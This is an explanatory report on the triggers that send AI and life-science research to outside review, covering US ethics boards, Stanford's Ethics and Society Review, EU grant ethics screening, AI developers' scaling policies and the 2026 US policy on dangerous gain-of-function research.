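# When AI research projects are sent to outside review: triggers, evasion and capability evaluations

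## What outside review is and what can trigger it

Most AI research goes ahead after internal review, which is a check by people who answer to the organisation running the project, such as a manager or head of department. Outside review is a check by people who do not answer to that organisation and who can report a different conclusion. A trigger is the stated condition that moves a project from internal to outside review, and a referral is the act of sending the project to the next reviewer. Universities, governments and AI companies each have their own triggers, and a single AI project can meet several of them or none.

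### Why an organisation may misjudge its own project

People who have planned a project usually want it to go ahead, and at AI companies they have commercial reasons to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, and safety teams under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early. The same conflict of interest exists on a smaller scale in university departments. Some low-risk studies on people are exempt from full ethics review, and US rules don't specify who decides whether a study is exempt, so the investigator can make that decision. HHS, the US health department, has long advised against this because of the conflict of interest and because investigators may not know the rules in detail.

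Apart from bias, developers may lack the knowledge to recognize a risk. A scrupulous machine-learning team can still not know what would worry a virologist. Brundage and colleagues think developers have a limited view of the harm their systems can do after deployment, and that close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts. As evidence that outsiders notice problems, they cite testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who found safety problems in models before release that the developers then fixed. This evidence is decent, though it comes from companies that volunteered for the tests.

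Another problem is that a laboratory that releases something dangerous gets the credit, while most of the damage falls on others. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues apply an older argument to AI. This argument, called the unilateralist's curse, holds that when many groups can each take a risky step alone, the least cautious group decides for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that ten laboratories independently find the same dangerous method, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A single reviewer with the same error rate, deciding for all ten, would let the method out 10 per cent of the time. Real laboratories share training and assumptions, so their mistakes overlap and the true gap is smaller.

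Wasil and colleagues proposed that AI companies set up review boards with members from their own safety and security teams. Such boards could lower each company's error rate, but they would not change the number of companies deciding alone. Anthropic, a leading developer, argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge whose safety arguments are adequate.

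None of this makes outsiders better judges in general, since insiders know which runs failed and which colleague was uneasy. Brundage and colleagues, who favour outside audits, accept that independent assessors often lack the access they need to assess risk. Referrals also take time and money, and the burden may fall on the cautious organisations.

### Four systems that send work to reviewers

Research on people goes to an ethics board. In the United States this is an institutional review board (IRB), which works under federal regulations called the Common Rule to protect study participants.

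The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) covers biological research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Federal agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research, roughly defined as experiments that would make a biological agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society. They must send borderline proposals to a new independent third-party review body (ITPRB).

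US export controls restrict who can receive certain equipment, software and technical knowledge. Before sending any of these abroad, or in some cases sharing them with a foreign national in the US, a company or university works out the item's export control classification number (ECCN), the code that shows which export rules apply. If those rules require a licence, government officials decide whether to grant it.

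The newest of the four is a set of policies that AI companies have written for themselves. Anthropic and several competitors specify levels of ability at which they must take further steps with a model, occasionally including outside review. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now also apply to these companies.

### How far outside a reviewer stands

Some reviewers are further outside a project than others. Someone from another team hasn't worked on the project but has the same employer as the researchers. A regulator has a different employer, but usually has little day-to-day knowledge of the work.

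| Reviewer | What the reviewer can see | Power to stop the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colleague from another team | Nearly everything, including informal doubts | None, unless management grants a veto |
| The university's own IRB | Study plan, consent forms, reports of injuries; may observe the research | Can refuse, demand changes or suspend |
| Hired evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Usually none; may be free to publish |
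| National body such as the ITPRB | The institution's full risk assessment and safety plan | Recommends; the funder decides |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, if it looks | Can refuse a licence or impose penalties, within its remit |

An IRB is less independent than the ITPRB but has more power. It is closer to an internal reviewer than its reputation suggests. Under the regulations, which HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out, a board needs at least five members, and only one of them must have no tie to the institution. Yet if the board refuses a study, no university official can approve it. The ITPRB's members must have no conflicts of interest, and they come from fields as far apart as microbiology and law enforcement, but they can only advise the funding agency.

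It is unclear whether a funding agency counts as an outside reviewer, because it does not run the laboratory but has an interest in research that it chose to support. GAO (the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress) points out that agencies within HHS both fund pathogen research and carry it out themselves. The magazine Reason (2025) made a related complaint that, under a 2024 policy that never took effect, funders would still have decided which experiments deserved tougher scrutiny. Biosafety advocates would prefer a body entirely outside the funding department, which would require an act of Congress.

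A reviewer who depends on fees has a reason to please whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Most IRBs are at universities, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), but some belong to no research institution and work for those that do the research. *Investigation Spotlights Rise of For-Profit Ethics Boards in Research*, published by Mad in America, reports GAO figures showing that these independent boards did 48 per cent of the reviews of federally regulated drug research in 2021, up from 25 per cent a decade earlier, although they make up only 2 per cent of US boards. Boards under two for-profit companies, WCG Clinical and Advarra, did about 92 per cent of that independent work. These figures show that the market is concentrated, but not that its boards are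 lenient.

Evaluators of AI models are in an even weaker position. Brundage and colleagues found that most get the same access to a model as any customer and rely on the company's goodwill for anything more. Anthropic's policy is more generous on paper. It provides for outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which are periodic published assessments of the catastrophic risks of its models. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and may publish their criticism, but the chief executive and a senior colleague still make the decision.

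Regulators can have a lot of power but know little about what they oversee. HHS oversees about 2,300 institutional review boards (IRBs). GAO reported that one HHS agency aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, a rate at which it would need at least 575 years to visit every board once.

### Four kinds of trigger

A list-based trigger applies when the work involves a named item. For example, if a laboratory orders a bacterium on a government list of dangerous pathogens, the order alone sends the project to review. Anyone can apply such a rule without expert judgment. But it doesn't cover newly engineered organisms that aren't on the list, and it requires review even for harmless work with a listed organism.

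An outcome-based trigger applies when the work could lead to a described result, whatever materials it uses. An experiment that might make an influenza virus spread more easily would go to review, whichever strain the laboratory used. The US biology policy moved from list-based to outcome-based triggers in July 2026. Research on a new organism no longer avoids review because the organism is unlisted, but somebody now has to forecast what an experiment might do. The policy defines research as having the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". Honest experts can easily disagree about whether an experiment meets that standard.

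A status-based trigger depends on who funds the work, who takes part and where it happens. A sleep experiment on students must go to an IRB if it has a federal grant, but may not have to if a company pays for it, even though the risk to the students is the same.

A capability-based trigger applies when tests show that an AI model can do a specified thing. For example, a company might promise to call in outside reviewers once its model can do the work of the company's own research staff. Someone has to run a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do, to find out whether the trigger applies, and a test done with little effort may miss the ability.

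Real rules combine these kinds of trigger. The July 2026 ban is based on outcomes, but its exception for purely computational biology depends on status. The ban covers that biology only if the work involves a country, institution or person of concern, and the government is to keep a list of those.

### Missed cases and needless referrals

Any trigger can produce missed cases, where a project that needed outside review never gets it, and needless referrals, where a project is sent to outside review unnecessarily. Widening a trigger usually reduces missed cases but adds needless referrals, and narrowing it does the opposite.

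Missed cases are harder to see than needless referrals. Researchers complain about needless referrals, and reviewers can count the proposals they readily approve. A missed case leaves at most a negative determination, which is a recorded decision that the project did not meet the trigger, and sometimes it leaves no record. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) examines a federal system with this weakness. From 2017, HHS required funding agencies to refer proposals that they "reasonably anticipated" would create or involve high-risk pathogens. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, GAO thought the phrase was so open to interpretation that HHS could not be sure it was receiving every proposal it should.

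Reason reports that the federal panel that gave such experiments extra vetting reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. This could mean that the referrals were unnecessary or that the worrying proposals never reached the panel, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Projects, models and results

People can refer three different things for review: a project, a model or a finished result.

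A project is a plan of work, which reviewers can change or stop before any of it is carried out. A model lasts beyond the project that produced it. Its developers learn much of what it can do only after training, users find uses for it that nobody proposed, and the company keeps updating it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within weeks. A result is information, such as a paper, a dataset or a set of designs, and reviewers must decide whether and how to share it. Wasil and colleagues stress that a laboratory can later publish what it has withheld but cannot take back what it has published. Public model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are both a model and a result, since anyone can run them and the developer cannot recall them.

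Much confusion comes from applying a rule made for one of these objects to another. An IRB that approves a study with volunteers has approved a project. Under federal rules, the board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn, so its approval is no evidence that the model is safe to release. Readers may still take "ethics approval" in a published paper to mean that. Conversely, if a model does nothing alarming in its safety tests, the team may take this as clearance for a laboratory experiment on the model's designs, which no tester looked at. The outside reviewers of an Anthropic Risk Report comment on the company's account of its models; they do not approve particular research projects.

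### An invented project

A hypothetical project, called the capsid project here, contains all three objects. A university and an AI company adapt a large existing model to design capsids, the protein shells of viruses, which can carry gene therapies into a patient's cells. Sixty volunteers try the model on design tasks while the team records how they do; none of them receives a therapy. One team member is a foreign student with the same access to the code and the model as everyone else. Some months later, the team makes the best designs in a laboratory, tests whether they work and writes up the findings. Nobody involved means any harm, and much of the work is routine. The partners have not yet agreed who will pay for which part, and under a status-based trigger that choice can determine whether the project gets any outside review.

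## Deciding whether a study goes to an ethics board

A US research team can determine whether its study has to go to an IRB by answering five questions based on the Common Rule: Is the work research? Does it involve human subjects? Does a federal agency support it, or has the institution promised to review it anyway? Is it exempt? If it isn't, how much of the board has to review it? If the answer to any of the first three is "no", the study does not have to go to an IRB. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports that most AI research at Stanford University goes ahead without IRB review.

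The current version of the rule took effect in 2018. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) reports that HHS has given notice of a revision to lighten the burden on researchers. Gill opposes the plan.

### Is it research, and is it about people?

HHS's text of the rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Whether a project meets this definition depends on what the team intends. Duke University Health System (2026) tells investigators that work can count as research even if nobody publishes it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research* (2025), Kacey Pratt, then interim head of the IRB office at the University of California San Diego, gives the example of a chatbot for learning French. Building one for yourself is probably not research, because the result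 is useful only to you, but building one to help anyone learn French probably is. The rule also excludes some activities, including journalism and operational work that an agency has authorized for intelligence or defence.

A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" gathers information in one of two ways. The investigator may interact with the person, or change something in their surroundings, and study what happens. Or the investigator may obtain or generate identifiable private information, such as a medical record. Information is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is.

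A study can involve talking to people without being about them. Pratt imagines a survey that asks farm workers about the farm's policy on antibiotics. The survey is an interaction with the workers, but Pratt leaves open whether it is about them or the farm. The same question comes up constantly in AI research, where people often take part in a study so that researchers can learn about a model.

The word "readily" is also becoming harder to apply because AI may be able to identify people in records stripped of their names. For this reason, the University of Washington changed its reading of "human subject" in August 2025, and some AI studies using de-identified data now need IRB review. The change covers only studies led by its School of Medicine that enrol the university's patients or use its medical data. Federal agencies could make a similar change without a new rule, because they are supposed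 to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years, with advice from re-identification experts.

### Who pays, and what the institution has promised

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. In 2015 the government proposed extending it to clinical trials without federal funding, but dropped the idea from the final rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), published in the Federal Register. So the Common Rule often won't apply to a study that an AI company pays for and runs with its own staff. Medical products are an exception because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for studies that test medical devices, which can include diagnostic software. Those studies can't use most of the Common Rule's exemptions.

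An institution that does federally supported research on people must give a written assurance that it will follow the rule. Some institutions go further than the rule requires. Duke University Health System requires its IRB to review research on people by any employee or student acting in that role, whoever funds it and wherever it takes place. Researchers there can't avoid the board by finding a private sponsor, which could take a study outside the rule at an institution without such a policy.

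### Exempt studies and who may declare them

Eight categories of research on people are exempt from most of the Common Rule, and three of them cover a lot of AI work.

The second category covers surveys, interviews, educational tests and observation of public behaviour. A study qualifies if the records don't readily identify anyone, or if disclosing the answers wouldn't put people at risk of prosecution or damage their finances, jobs or reputations. If the records do identify people and the answers could hurt them, the study can still be exempt, provided an IRB first checks the privacy arrangements in what is called a limited review.

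The third category covers "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, and unlikely to do lasting harm or cause offence. HHS's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under various noise conditions.

The fourth category covers the reuse of existing information. It applies if the information is publicly available, or if the investigator records it without identities and does not try to contact or re-identify anyone.

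HHS advises against letting investigators exempt their own studies, but the advice isn't binding, and HHS has described an arrangement that comes close to allowing it. For certain categories, an institution can write a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The researcher fills it in, files it with the right office and starts work at once, without anyone having to read the form first. HHS says the procedure must lead to correct determinations, but an institution can only know whether it does if somebody checks a sample later. HHS recommends that institutions record which exemption applied, so that auditors can check. The 2015 proposals would have required institutions to make these decisions in specified ways, but the government dropped that requirement too.

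Duke University Health System is stricter and doesn't let researchers exempt their own studies. A qualified board member must also confirm that an exempt study carries no more than minimal risk, selects participants fairly and protects their privacy. Elsewhere, an exemption may mean only that a researcher ticked the right boxes, so a reader who sees just the word "exempt" in a published paper can't tell whether anyone else read the plan.

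### How much of the board has to look

Studies that aren't exempt go to one board member for expedited review or to the whole board. Expedited review is for work that appears on a federal list and carries minimal risk, meaning no more risk than people encounter in daily life or in routine medical and psychological tests. In the table below, all the examples except the second are Pratt's.

| Route | Who looks | Can they refuse the study? | AI example |
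| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt | Whoever the institution names, possibly the investigator | No, though they can find that it isn't exempt | Adults talk to a person and an AI and guess which is human |
| Exempt with limited review | One board member is enough | Only the full board can | Named people describe illegal things they have done with chatbots |
| Expedited | The chair or an experienced member | Only the full board can | Participants record their speech for a study of how AI produces dialects |
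| Full board | The members, at a meeting | Yes, by majority | An AI guides blindfolded people through busy streets |

Follow-up also differs. The board must re-review, at least once a year, most studies that needed a full meeting. Studies that had an expedited or limited review don't need this yearly check unless the board decides they do, so if a team's chatbot changes halfway through, the team may be the only people who know. The team must report changes to the board before making them, but it first has to recognize that updating a model counts as a change to the study.

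### What boards look for in AI studies

Boards have started to write their own guidance for AI. *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026) gives the view of a reviewer at Emory University, not the university's official policy. In Huang's view, a fault in an AI system concerns the board if it affects participants and could change what the board requires. If a model makes mistakes in outlining brain tumours on old scans and nobody uses the results for treatment, Huang regards this as a scientific problem. A chatbot that invents advice for a participant with cancer may be a safety problem.

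Emory's application form identifies studies that use advanced AI, and an AI expert joins the review if needed. Huang would usually want an expert when participants talk to a chatbot without a fixed script, when AI influences treatment or eligibility, or when a system can act on its own in ways that affect participants. An expert would also be useful if the team plans to distribute a model trained on identifiable records, since the model may reveal information from them. Participants can't easily withdraw their data from such a model, because deleting someone's clinical notes doesn't remove the notes' influence on it. Removing that influence may require retraining, and Huang advises teams not to promise removal unless they can do it.

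The University of Washington divides the development of medical AI into discovery, translation (which includes performance testing) and deployment. Its ethics board reviews one stage at a time, and each new stage needs a new application or an amendment. The first two stages must not affect anyone's care and usually get expedited review, while deployment is more likely to go to the full board. Reviewing each stage separately is sensible because it prevents approval to explore old records from becoming approval to use the model on patients.

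There is little evidence on how boards handle AI protocols in practice. Pratt's office mostly saw data sharing that was either exempt or not research on human subjects. When experimental medical AI reached the full board, the board usually found that it posed no significant risk under the FDA's rules. Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) argue that boards struggle to keep up with AI, which causes delays and gaps in risk assessment. They propose matching review to a project's stage of development, much as Washington does, but they don't measure how often boards get AI studies wrong.

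### Common kinds of AI work

Researchers who scrape public posts usually need no IRB review, either because the posts aren't private information or because the fourth exemption applies. Universities disagree about what is public. The University of Pennsylvania's *Use of Social Media as a Research Activity* treats data from publicly available accounts or platforms as outside human subjects research. The University of Maine's *Using Social Media for Research Purposes* doesn't count a post as public if readers have to register to see it, and requires review for collecting it. A dataset from a site that anyone can join might therefore need review at one university and not at another. UMass Amherst lets researchers ask for a formal determination, though its office may want a full protocol out of caution.

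A study can be exempt from review even if the people whose posts it uses would mind. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) treats institutional review as one consideration alongside law, ethics and scientific quality.

**Benchmarks with no participants.** A test that only scores a model's answers to questions involves no living individual, so it doesn't need IRB review, even if the questions are about making weapons. Many teams also want to know how well people do on the same test, and recruiting people to take it brings in human subjects. That part of the study would probably be exempt as an educational test.

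Companies hire red-teamers to try to make a model misbehave. If a study records only what the model did, the red-teamers resemble Pratt's farm workers, and the study is arguably not about them. If it also compares testers by background, or examines how they cope with disturbing material, they become subjects. This is an odd result, because reading hours of abusive text carries the same risk to the tester in both cases.

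**Chatbot persuasion experiments.** A study in which a chatbot tries to change people's opinions clearly involves human subjects. It may fit the third exemption if adults agree to a short conversation on a harmless topic. A team that lets participants think they are talking to a human can use the exemption only if the participants have agreed beforehand to be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purpose of the research. The exemption can't cover people who never agreed to take part, as in Facebook's experiment on users' moods or the University of Zurich team's AI-written comments on Reddit. It is also debatable whether a lasting change of opinion is an "adverse" effect, and a board that takes the word seriously would want to know what the chatbot is arguing for.

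To test whether a model helps novices, some trials have one group of beginners attempt a difficult task with the model and another group attempt it without. The beginners are subjects because the trial measures their performance. An hour of written answers might be exempt, but several weeks of laboratory work would not be "brief" and would need expedited or full-board review. The board would consider laboratory accidents, consent and privacy, but it is not supposed to consider that the trial might show outsiders how useful the model is for making a pathogen.

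### The limit on long-range effects

This restriction comes from section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule. A board must decide whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits, but it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule's example is an effect on public policy.

There is a good case for the limit. No university official can overrule an IRB's refusal, so a board free to weigh social consequences could stop research on policing or immigration because its members feared what the findings might lead to. The public-policy example suggests that the rule's drafters worried about this. Boards would also be poor forecasters. They are set up to protect participants, and members who can judge a consent form may not know how a new algorithm will spread. With so many boards making separate predictions, similar projects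 would get different decisions.

Boards may count the importance of the expected knowledge as a benefit, but they may not count the harm that others could do with it. Kusterbeck quotes a description of the board's task with the same imbalance, in which benefits to society and participants must exceed risks to participants. PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, from an association for research-ethics professionals, uses the example of a 2017 study that claimed to recognize sexual orientation from faces. The researchers had trained their algorithm on social media images of people who were open about their sexuality. Critics feared that governments that punish homosexuality would use the algorithm. A board could have asked about the privacy of the people in the pictures, but the danger to people such a government might later scan was outside its remit.

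This objection is stronger for AI research, since a study may produce a working tool as well as a finding. If a team posts its model's weights when it publishes, misuse could begin the same day, which is hard to call a long-range effect. A bold board might argue that the release is part of the study plan and therefore open to review. The wording leaves some room for this argument, but the board would still have to connect the harm to the people in the study.

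The case for the limit seems to me strongest as an argument about who should hold a veto, and much weaker as a reason for nobody to look at what it excludes. Deleting the sentence would also do less than its critics might hope. A benchmark on dangerous biology, or a training run without personal data, has no human subjects, so it would never reach the board.

### Stanford's separate review of harm to society

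Stanford has tried to fill this gap with a different trigger, the grant application. Since 2020 its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) has examined proposals for grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Under the original design, HAI would not release the money until the review was complete. Margaret Levi, one of the founders, calls the ESR "more of a collaborative than a compliance model" in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

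Applicants write a short statement of the risks their work poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain what they will do about those risks. Bernstein and colleagues added the second requirement after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. HAI first chooses, on merit, the proposals it would like to fund. At least two academics then read each of these, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must respond before it will recommend funding. It can also recommend refusal, but HAI makes the final decision.

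In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response on 16 of them (39 per cent), made up of all six large grants and 10 of the 35 smaller ones. It eventually supported every project. The discussions produced some specific commitments, such as an agreement by a team building AI tutors to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

For 26 of the 35 smaller grants, the reviewers raised risks that the applicants had missed. Applicants mentioned dual use (the possibility that someone could use the technology for harm) in 10 statements, and panellists brought it up in another eight cases. Applicants also discussed matters that belonged with the IRB, such as consent, in 14 statements, which suggests that many researchers think of ethics mainly as protecting participants.

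Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, though some only if required, and 58 per cent thought it had influenced their project's design. In interviews, however, only four of 16 people could name a concrete change, although six others said it was too early in their projects to tell. One interviewee had already collected the data that the panel was worried about. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand and that some people applied because of the review. I think these results are good evidence that researchers will accept such a process, but weak evidence that it prevents harm.

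Although the panel is separate from the project, its work is also closer to internal than to outside review. Its members are Stanford academics judging Stanford colleagues, and the first round of comments is anonymous to avoid damaging working relationships.

Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that, by November 2024, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, covering $67 million in funding. Bias came up in 80 per cent of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. In one case, researchers planned a model to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and saw that someone could use it to find poisons. They proposed to publicize its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was too little for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies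 and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the ESR for help. The ESR then began work on a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The requirement still applied in Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for about 25 awards of up to $75,000 each. Applicants had to include a one-page ESR statement, and the panel's recommendations were among the selection criteria. But a Stanford team funded elsewhere isn't subject to this requirement, no matter how dangerous its project is.

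### Ethics review of European grants

The European Union has also attached ethics review to funding, on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the ethics procedure for every proposal in line for a grant under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. Applicants filled in a checklist of the issues they saw in their own work. In one large scheme, staff at the funding body decided which of the apparently unproblematic proposals needed a full screening. Another scheme sent most of its proposals to screening automatically. At least two independent outside experts carried out each screening, and the most serious cases got a longer assessment.

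This design has an advantage over a US exemption checklist because someone other than the applicant checks proposals that declare no problem. It also covers projects without human subjects. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) reports that the European guidelines on generative AI in research, by contrast, are not binding, and that their third version came out in May 2026.

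### The capsid project at the ethics board

The capsid project's user study is research, and its sixty volunteers are human subjects because the team records how each one performs. If the team recorded only the quality of the model's designs, it could argue that it was studying the model rather than the volunteers.

The third question depends on the funding, which the partners have not yet settled. If a federal grant pays for the user study, the Common Rule applies. If the company pays and its own employees run the sessions, it may have no duty to consult a board. A university with a policy like Duke's would still require review if its staff or students ran the sessions.

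Even then, the study would probably be exempt, because a short design task on a computer is much like solving a puzzle and the team can keep names out of its records. Someone at the university might read the consent information and the privacy plan, or the team might file a checklist and begin the same day. Nobody would have to examine what the designed capsids could do, and the board would not review the later laboratory work, because it involves no volunteers. If the team were at Stanford and wanted HAI funding, it would also have to explain who might misuse a model that designs viral shells.

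## Deciding whether biological work goes to federal review

An ethics board protects the people in a study, so it has no reason to review the laboratory stage of a project that designs viral shells. That stage may have to go to federal reviewers, depending on what the experiments could produce. In the past, a laboratory could often tell whether its work needed federal review by checking a list of pathogens. Under the July 2026 policy, the lead scientist has to predict what an experiment might do and sign a statement about it.

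### From lists of pathogens to predicted outcomes

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science work whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The first federal policy on it, in 2012, covered review by funding agencies. A second, in 2014, covered review by universities and other institutions, which had to set up a committee if they worked with any of 15 named agents and toxins. A project met the trigger only if it used one of the 15 and involved certain kinds of experiment, such as making the agent more harmful, so the same experiment on an unlisted virus did not count.

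A separate system grew out of work on bird flu. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) describes two studies, published in 2012, in which researchers altered the H5N1 virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. In late 2014 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. A framework followed in 2017 for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that could spread uncontrollably and that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent. Under it, agencies within HHS had to send the department any proposal they expected to create, transfer or use such a pathogen.

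In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a single policy to replace these. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, described it as a merger and revision of the two DURC policies and the 2017 documents. A year later an executive order required OSTP to replace it too, which led to the current policy.

The new policy's seven outcomes, however, come almost word for word from the kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. The government has removed the list of agents to which they applied, but the Federal Select Agent Program still uses a list to control who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. One experiment can therefore fall under both a list-based rule and an outcome-based rule.

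### Four referrals under the 2017 framework

From 2018 to July 2025, NIH referred only four projects to the 2017 framework's review group, according to GAO. Researchers changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable for funding, and HHS did not fund the fourth. For two of the projects, the group recommended changes to lower the risk and raise the benefit, but concluded that no safer method could answer the same scientific question.

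Over much of the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year involving the agents and toxins on the DURC list. Many of them probably did not need the group's review, since plenty of research on a listed pathogen does nothing to enhance it. GAO also describes a step before referral that may help explain the low number. A committee at NIH's infectious-disease institute decided whether a proposal needed the department's review. The researchers could then go through with the review, change or remove the part that required it, or submit a new proposal. The public count leaves out any project whose researchers removed that part. Some of those projects may have become safer because of the trigger, although no reviewer outside the agency saw them.

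In 2023, GAO objected to the vague referral wording. It also recommended that HHS adopt standard terms and tell the public more about who sat on the group and how they applied their criteria. GAO repeated an older recommendation that one federal body assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private research. All these recommendations were still open in December 2025.

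The January 2026 criticism concerned secrecy. HHS agencies had sent the White House a report on the risks they found in DURC projects and the precautions they took, but the public got only fragments. FDA officials told GAO that they did not publish such information because nobody required them to. Officials at two other HHS agencies favoured publishing more, and their suggestions included how many proposals agencies reviewed and how many they turned down because of risk. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. Those figures would help explain why the group saw only four projects.

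### What the 2026 policy covers

The U.S. Government policy applies to research with a "biological agent" that could have one of seven outcomes. In plain words, the research

1. makes the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules;
2. weakens a useful immune response to the agent or a vaccine against it;
3. makes the agent resistant to treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
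4. makes it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changes which species or tissues it infects;
6. makes people, animals or plants more susceptible to it; or
7. recreates an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The definition of an agent covers any microorganism or infectious material, and any natural or synthetic component of one, that can cause disease or other harm to a living thing, or spoil food, water, equipment or natural resources.

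The outcomes alone would cover much ordinary biology. For example, scientists who test vaccines often breed mice that can catch a human virus, which arguably makes an animal population more susceptible to it. Under a second test, meant to exclude such work, the research must also be capable of leading to "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses for an important farm product. Smaller harms in several sectors can add up to a significant one. The harm may also be an information hazard, meaning knowledge that would help someone do damage.

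Work that passes both tests is either DGOF or "potential DGOF." It is DGOF, and can't receive federal money, if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes. It is potential DGOF if it could have such an outcome. An agency may fund potential DGOF research only after the ITPRB has reviewed it and recommended it as falling outside the prohibited category.

Under a footnote in the policy, when research will contribute to vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures, reviewers should weigh that benefit against the possible harm. The policy contains no method for doing so, and experts disagree about how large the benefit is. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that research of this kind had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. None of the literature GAO examined identified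 an outbreak that had definitely come from such work, although one source and two of the experts raised the possibility that COVID-19 had. With so little evidence about either the benefit or the harm, two careful committees could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment.

### How likely is "non-trivial"?

Research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. They need not be confident that it will happen, but a technically possible outcome doesn't count if it is highly unlikely.

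Suppose a laboratory studies tuberculosis by deleting genes from the bacterium, one in each strain, to find out which ones it needs to cause disease. Deleting a gene usually weakens the bacterium or makes no difference, but suppose experts put the chance of a more harmful strain at 2 per cent for each deletion. One might call that highly unlikely for a single strain. If the laboratory plans to make thirty strains, however, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is more harmful is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. Whether a more harmful strain counts as highly unlikely therefore depends on whether the expert is judging one strain or the whole project, and the definition doesn't specify which. The larger figure seems more natural to use, since the investigator signs a statement about the proposed research as a whole.

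The laboratory would still have to consider the consequences. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so a somewhat more aggressive strain might never threaten the health system. A strain that also resisted the main drugs would be more likely to. For the project without drug resistance, one investigator could reasonably attest that it is not potential DGOF, and another could just as reasonably refer it.

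The policy defines the phrase "has the potential", but its definition of potential DGOF uses "could potentially result" instead. The two phrases presumably mean the same thing, but a cautious lawyer could read the second as covering outcomes that are merely possible. A university that followed this advice would refer far more projects to federal review.

### From the investigator to the ITPRB

The investigator must first determine, before applying for federal money, whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to the answer in writing. If they think it may be either, they must prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits with their institution's review entity, a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences. The institution's designated contact for DGOF, a separate official, certifies that each application is accurate.

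This stage is internal review. Committee members cannot have a conflict of interest with the research they review, but they can all work for the institution, whereas even an IRB needs one member from outside. The policy encourages institutions to include someone from the local community but doesn't require it. The committee also prepares the analysis with the investigator, so it partly reviews its own work.

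The funding agency then checks every life-science proposal it is considering for funding, including those with a negative attestation, for DGOF that the applicant missed. This is better than relying on the applicant alone, but, like the 2017 framework, it depends on programme staff noticing the problem. If the agency is interested in a potential DGOF proposal, it requests a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan and passes them to the ITPRB.

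The ITPRB should make its recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the papers, "to the extent practicable". The target is 30 days in a declared public health or agricultural emergency, or if the work is critical to national security. Each year the ITPRB must publish a report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. The report would address part of GAO's complaint about secrecy, though it would reveal little about projects that never reached the ITPRB.

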